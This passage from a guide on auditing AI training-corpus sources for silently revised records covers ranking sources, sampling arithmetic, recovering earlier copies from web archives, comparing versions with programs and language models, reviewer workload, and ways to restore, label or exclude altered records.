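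8. Restore the earlier version, keep both versions with their dates, label the record or exclude it.

### Ranking the sources

A holder has a motive to revise a record that could embarrass it, cost it money or get it into trouble with a government. It has the ability if it can replace the public copy without anyone else's agreement. The table gives a possible ranking, from most to least in need of checking.

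| Source | Motive | Ability to revise unseen | Suggested check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed database of old journals | Strong if the supplier answers to a censor | High | All contents lists against print, then full texts on sensitive subjects |
| Ministry website | Strong on some subjects | High | Every record on those subjects and a sample of the rest |
| News website | Moderate | High if it blocks outside archives | A sample, plus stories that no other source reports |
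| Wikipedia | Strong for some editors | Low | Page histories of disputed articles |
| Library scans of old books | Weak | Moderate | A small sample against another library's copies |

A developer who licenses a collection can ask the supplier for evidence of its controls. InterPARES describes an audit trail that records every interaction an officer has with a record, except perhaps viewing it. A supplier with no such trail should move up the ranking. A supplier with a trail still needs outside checks, because the supplier controls the trail.

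### Saving the raw capture

The text in a training corpus is usually what archivists call a "simple copy", which reproduces a record's content but not its form. InterPARES distinguishes this from an imitative copy, which reproduces both, and from a copy identical to the original. A developer who keeps only the simple copy can't later check whether the page had a correction notice, so the server's original response is worth keeping too.

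InterPARES also requires an archive to document how each act of copying affected a record's form and content. For a corpus, a PREMIS event record could do this if it also listed what the extraction program removes.

### How many random checks are enough

If a share *p* of a source's records is revised, a randomly chosen record is unrevised with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* randomly chosen records are all unrevised with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one revised record in *n* random checks is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

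The digital versions of the two Chinese law journals lacked about 11 percent of the printed pages. If a developer had looked up 30 random printed pages, the chance of finding at least one missing would have been 1 − 0.89^30, or about 97 percent. If only one record in 10,000 is revised, a developer must check about 30,000 random records to have a 95 percent chance of finding a revised one. When the share of revised records, *p*, is small, a 95 percent chance requires roughly 3/*p* checks.

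| Share revised | Example | Chance that 30 checks find one | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | Health datasets that Freilich and Kesselheim compared | Over 99.9% | 5 |
| 11% | Pages missing from the law journals | 97% | 26 |
| 0.96% | Ruwiki articles with changed text | 25% | 311 |
| 0.01% | Invented | 0.3% | 29,956 |

The formula assumes that every original record has an equal chance of selection. Someone who picked articles from the Chinese databases' own contents lists would never pick a missing one, so the selection has to come from the printed contents pages.

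It also assumes that each selected record has a reliable earlier copy, but many federal datasets lacked one. If revised records are more likely than unrevised ones to lack such a copy, the remaining sample will understate how common revision is.

The person checking may also overlook a revision, and a changed word is easier to overlook than a missing page. If checkers notice 80 percent of revisions, *p* in the formula becomes 0.8*p*, and the chance of success with 30 pages of the law journals falls from 97 to 94 percent.

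Finally, the formula assumes a collection much larger than the sample. If one record in a collection of 10,000 has been revised, a developer who never checks the same record twice needs 9,500 checks for a 95 percent chance of finding it.

A source can contain revised records even when a random sample turns up none. If a developer checks 300 random records and finds no revisions, they can be 95 percent confident that the revised share is below about 1 percent. A source with a million records could still contain nearly 10,000 revised ones.

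### When to check every record

Revisers seldom choose records at random. Suppose a source has a million records and somebody has revised 100 of the 2,000 on one banned subject, but none elsewhere. An auditor sampling the whole source at random would need to check about 30,000 records for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one revised record. An auditor sampling only the banned subject, where 5 percent of records are revised, would need to check 59 for the same chance.

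But those 59 checks would find only about three of the 100 revised records. To correct the corpus, the developer has to check all 2,000.

Random sampling is therefore enough to detect whether a holder has revised about 1 percent or more of its records, if the developer is willing to investigate or reject the whole source when it has. On subjects where the holder has a strong motive to revise, every record needs to be checked, especially when a record is the only source for what it reports.

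Popular records are another efficient place to look. Trokhymovych and colleagues found that the articles whose text Ruwiki changed drew 9.6 percent of Russian Wikipedia's page views, or 14.2 percent when counting all edited articles, including those with only new tags or images. If a developer picked articles in proportion to their page views, about 30 picks would give a 95 percent chance of including at least one with changed text, compared with 311 picks made uniformly at random. This would not help with obscure records.

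### Finding an earlier copy

For a single web page, the easiest tool is the Wayback Machine's "Changes" feature, which shows the differences between any two captures. The Internet Archive added it in 2019 using EDGI's comparison software (Paz and Gehrke, *How EDGI's Website Monitoring Team Uses an Open Source Tool*).

A larger search needs a program and some care with failed captures. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) collected old privacy policies from the Wayback Machine. Some policies had moved over the years, so the study used site maps to find their earlier addresses. It retried failed downloads up to three times, then checked every file and discarded the failures. Without that check, a stored error page could look like a removed record.

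They kept only the first capture of each distinct version. An auditor should also keep the date of the old version's last capture, because the change happened between that date and the first capture of the new version.

The Journalist's Resource lists many rescued collections of US government data, including the End of Term 2024 web crawls and a set of CDC datasets that volunteers uploaded before 28 January 2025. On 29 January, the Office of Personnel Management told agencies to take material down.

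### Lining up the versions

*Making Revisions Understandable*, a survey by Lan, Zhang and Dragut (2026), describes three steps for comparing two versions. A program first divides each version into paragraphs or sentences, then pairs each with its counterpart in the other version, then marks the words that differ. A mistake in an early step carries through to the later ones.

The Ruwiki study shows how pairing can work. Trokhymovych and colleagues listed the sentences that Ruwiki's editors had deleted or inserted. They treated a deleted and an inserted sentence as one changed sentence if their similarity was above 0.6. They measured similarity with the Levenshtein distance, the fewest characters you must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other.

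Turning "The flood killed eleven people." into "The flood killed seven people." takes two such changes. The longer sentence has 31 characters, so one common formula gives a similarity of 1 − 2/31, or 0.94. With that score, the program would pair the two sentences.

Algorithms built for other purposes can miss what an auditor is looking for. *TiC-LM* (2025), a benchmark for updating language models over time, includes an algorithm that separates changed from unchanged text in successive Wikipedia snapshots. It pairs paragraphs by position, so a new paragraph at the top of an article would make the ones below it look changed. It also checks only the articles in the newer snapshot, so deleted articles never appear in the results. This omission is harmless when collecting new training text, but an auditor must also check the older snapshot.

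Long documents are harder to compare. Cheng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Workflow-Level Design Principles for Trustworthy GenAI in Automotive System Engineering*, compared two versions of a car industry standard, each about 150 pages long. A language model asked to match the sections and list the changes in one go missed many changes. Working section by section gave better results. The combined answers of three models identified 79 percent of the relevant sections in the old version. After a simple check of shared vocabulary removed poor matches, 87 percent of the remaining matches were right, and the share of relevant sections found fell only slightly.

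About a fifth of the relevant old sections were therefore still missing, and a program could mistake their text for deleted text. To limit errors in the next step, Cheng and colleagues had the model quote the exact words from both versions for every change it reported, so that other programs could check them.

### How accurately programs find meaningful changes

The size of an edit is a poor measure of its importance, as the one-word edit to the flood article shows. Lan and colleagues describe a common division between surface edits, such as spelling and formatting, and edits that change meaning, such as adding information or correcting a fact.

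Simple rules can remove many of the harmless differences. A developer working on EDGI's monitoring project built filters for insignificant page changes, which he thought might be a large share of the total, and models that ranked the remaining changes for human analysts. *VersionRAG* (2025) describes using an ordinary program to find every changed line and then a language model to describe each change, so the model doesn't have to find the changes, though it may still misjudge them.

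Matching sentences across versions of a document is now fairly reliable, but deciding what a change means is harder. *GVD* (2026) lists an F1 score of 0.95 for sentence matching in NewsEdits, a collection of news articles in successive versions.

*WikiSTAR* (Ehrlich, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026), one of the best recent tests, had language models label 1,387 edits to Wikipedia articles on science with ten types of scientific change, or as non-scientific. GPT-5.4's average F1 score across the labels was 0.82, compared with 0.91 between human labelers. The table shows GPT-5.4's results for four types of change.

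| Type of change | Share of flags that were right | Share of changes found |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific information removed | 84% | 92% |
| New scientific information | 88% | 74% |
| Numbers added or changed | 75% | 86% |
| Change in scientific narrative | 54% | 70% |

The model was worst at recognising a changed narrative, the category closest to the rewording on Ruwiki. Its flags would probably be right less often in a complete page history, because meaningful edits are unusually common in the test set. But meaningful edits are also the hardest to label, so the researchers consider the test harder than ordinary use.

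It takes fewer resources to ask a model a multiple-choice question about each edit. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) tested this on 2,312 edits to scientific papers, with five possible reasons for each. Jev, a commercial model that gives a probability for every option, had an average F1 of 0.67 without any training examples. Using 500 labelled examples to improve the questions, and others to choose the best versions, raised this to 0.74. A model trained on the full dataset had scored 0.84.

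Jev's median cost across all the researchers' tests was $0.05 per 1,000 items, so classifying a million edits would cost about $50. When it did worse than specially trained models, the most common reason was a labelling rule that the label's name did not state. A developer should therefore write down what counts as a substantive change, including whether softening a verb or moving a paragraph down the page counts.

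Factual changes can be rare among edits to news articles. For *NewsEdits 2.0*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2024) had journalists label 9,200 sentence pairs and trained models to do the same. Their best model for factual edits had an F1 of only 0.59. When they applied their models to a large archive, factual edits ranged from 1.6 percent of edits to business stories to 5.9 percent of edits to political stories. Many of these would have been ordinary updates as events developed.

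Tests on artificial documents can overstate accuracy. In *SwissGov-RSD*, Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich (2025) asked systems to mark differences in meaning between the English version of Swiss government pages and the German, French or Italian version. The labels from a specially trained version of GPT-4o-mini correlated with human labels at about 0.8 on artificial documents, but only at 0.01 to 0.05 on the real pages. The best system reached 0.26 on the real pages, where the correlation between two people's labels was 0.44 to 0.65.

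Those models are now old, and comparing two languages is harder than comparing two English versions, so a current model should do better in an audit. But the gap is a good reason to test a detector on real revisions first. Developers could use the dataset of Ruwiki's changes that Trokhymovych and colleagues have published.

### How much people would have to read

All the rates in this example are invented. A developer has two versions of a million records, and the wording differs in 200,000 of them. The change is substantive in 4,000 of those, or 2 percent, and harmless in the other 196,000. A broad filter flags 90 percent of the substantive changes and 5 percent of the harmless ones. A narrow filter flags 80 percent and 1 percent, respectively. A person needs five minutes to read each flagged record.

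| | No filter | Broad filter | Narrow filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantive changes to read | 4,000 | 3,600 | 3,200 |
| Harmless changes to read | 196,000 | 9,800 | 1,960 |
| Share of flags that are right | 2% | 27% | 62% |
| Hours of reading | 16,667 | 1,117 | 430 |
| Substantive changes missed | 0 | 400 | 800 |

Someone who read for 1,500 hours a year would need about 11 years without a filter, nine months with the broad one and less than four months with the narrow one. The broad filter correctly passes about 95 percent of harmless changes, but these are so much more common than harmful ones that nearly three quarters of its flags are false alarms. A sensible compromise is to use the broad filter for subjects at the top of the ranking and the narrow one elsewhere.

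Five minutes may be too little for long records. Wastl and colleagues' annotators each spent 20 to 35 hours on about 130 pairs of pages, or roughly 9 to 16 minutes a pair, but they were marking every difference across two languages. In the study of privacy policies, people classified 3,463 edits by hand, which would take about 289 hours at five minutes each.

People also disagree about the hardest cases. Ehrlich and colleagues' annotators agreed less often on the label for changes in narrative than on other labels. A second reader for such cases would make the results more consistent but double the time spent on them.

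The number of flags is also a poor estimate of the number of revisions. The broad filter flags 13,400 of the 200,000 changed records, or 6.7 percent, although only 2 percent have a substantive change. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) documents the same kind of error in a detector of AI-written text. Without correction, the detector substantially overestimated the share of AI-written pages, even for the years before commercial language models.

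A developer who knows the filter's error rates can correct the estimate by subtracting the false alarm rate from the flagged share, then dividing by the detection rate minus the false alarm rate. Here the result is (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02, the true share. The correction estimates how many records have a substantive change, but people still have to read the flagged records to find out which ones do.

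### Restoring, keeping both, labelling or excluding

What to do with a revised record depends on who changed it and what evidence survives.

| Finding | Action |
|---|---|
| An intermediary altered its copy, as archive.today did | Restore the text from a reliable copy |
| The publisher altered its own record | Keep both versions, each with its date |
| The publisher announced a correction | Keep both versions and the notice |
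| The holder removed the record without a legal reason | Restore it and add the date of removal |
| A court or privacy law required removal | Exclude it and keep only a notice |
| No earlier copy survives, but the record is suspicious | Label the wording as unconfirmed, or exclude the record |

None of these actions settles whether a record is true.

A useful label also gives readers context. Sunlight Foundation's *Classifying changes to public access to information on US government websites* (2017) includes three questions about a removed page: is it still available elsewhere, is it in the agency's own archive, and did the agency give notice before people asked or only after? A developer could record the answers beside each restored record.

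One drawback of keeping both versions is that models can confuse them. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) tested nine models on questions about documents that had changed over time. Even when the models were given the relevant text, the best average score was 68.49 percent, and scores were well below that on tasks that depended on the version.

Explicit links between versions seem to help. *The Revision Is the Evidence* (2026) tested a system that tracks revisions to 5G phone standards. The questions covered 300 changed clauses, each as of the day before and the day after the new version came out. The system cited the right version both times in 96.3 percent of cases, compared with 84.3 percent for a model that only read the long documents.

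In both studies, models received the documents with the question, so neither study shows what a model would learn from training on two versions. The results do suggest that a developer should put the date in the text of each version and add a sentence stating which version it replaced or what replaced it.

### What defeats the procedure

The procedure fails if no earlier copy exists. A contradiction in the text may expose a careless revision, but it can't reveal the original wording.

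It also fails if one owner controls every copy, or if all the copies come from the same source, as with the veterans' table. The developer therefore has to find out who first collected each copy and when.

A revision made before the first capture is the hardest to guard against. If a crawler visits a news site every 30 days and the newspaper revises an article three days after publication, the crawler has only a 10 percent chance of having saved the original. Daily visits would catch that original but have only about a 4 percent chance of catching one that the newspaper revised after an hour. If the crawler misses the original, the first wording survives only if somebody copied it at publication, for example in an email newsletter or a news agency's feed.
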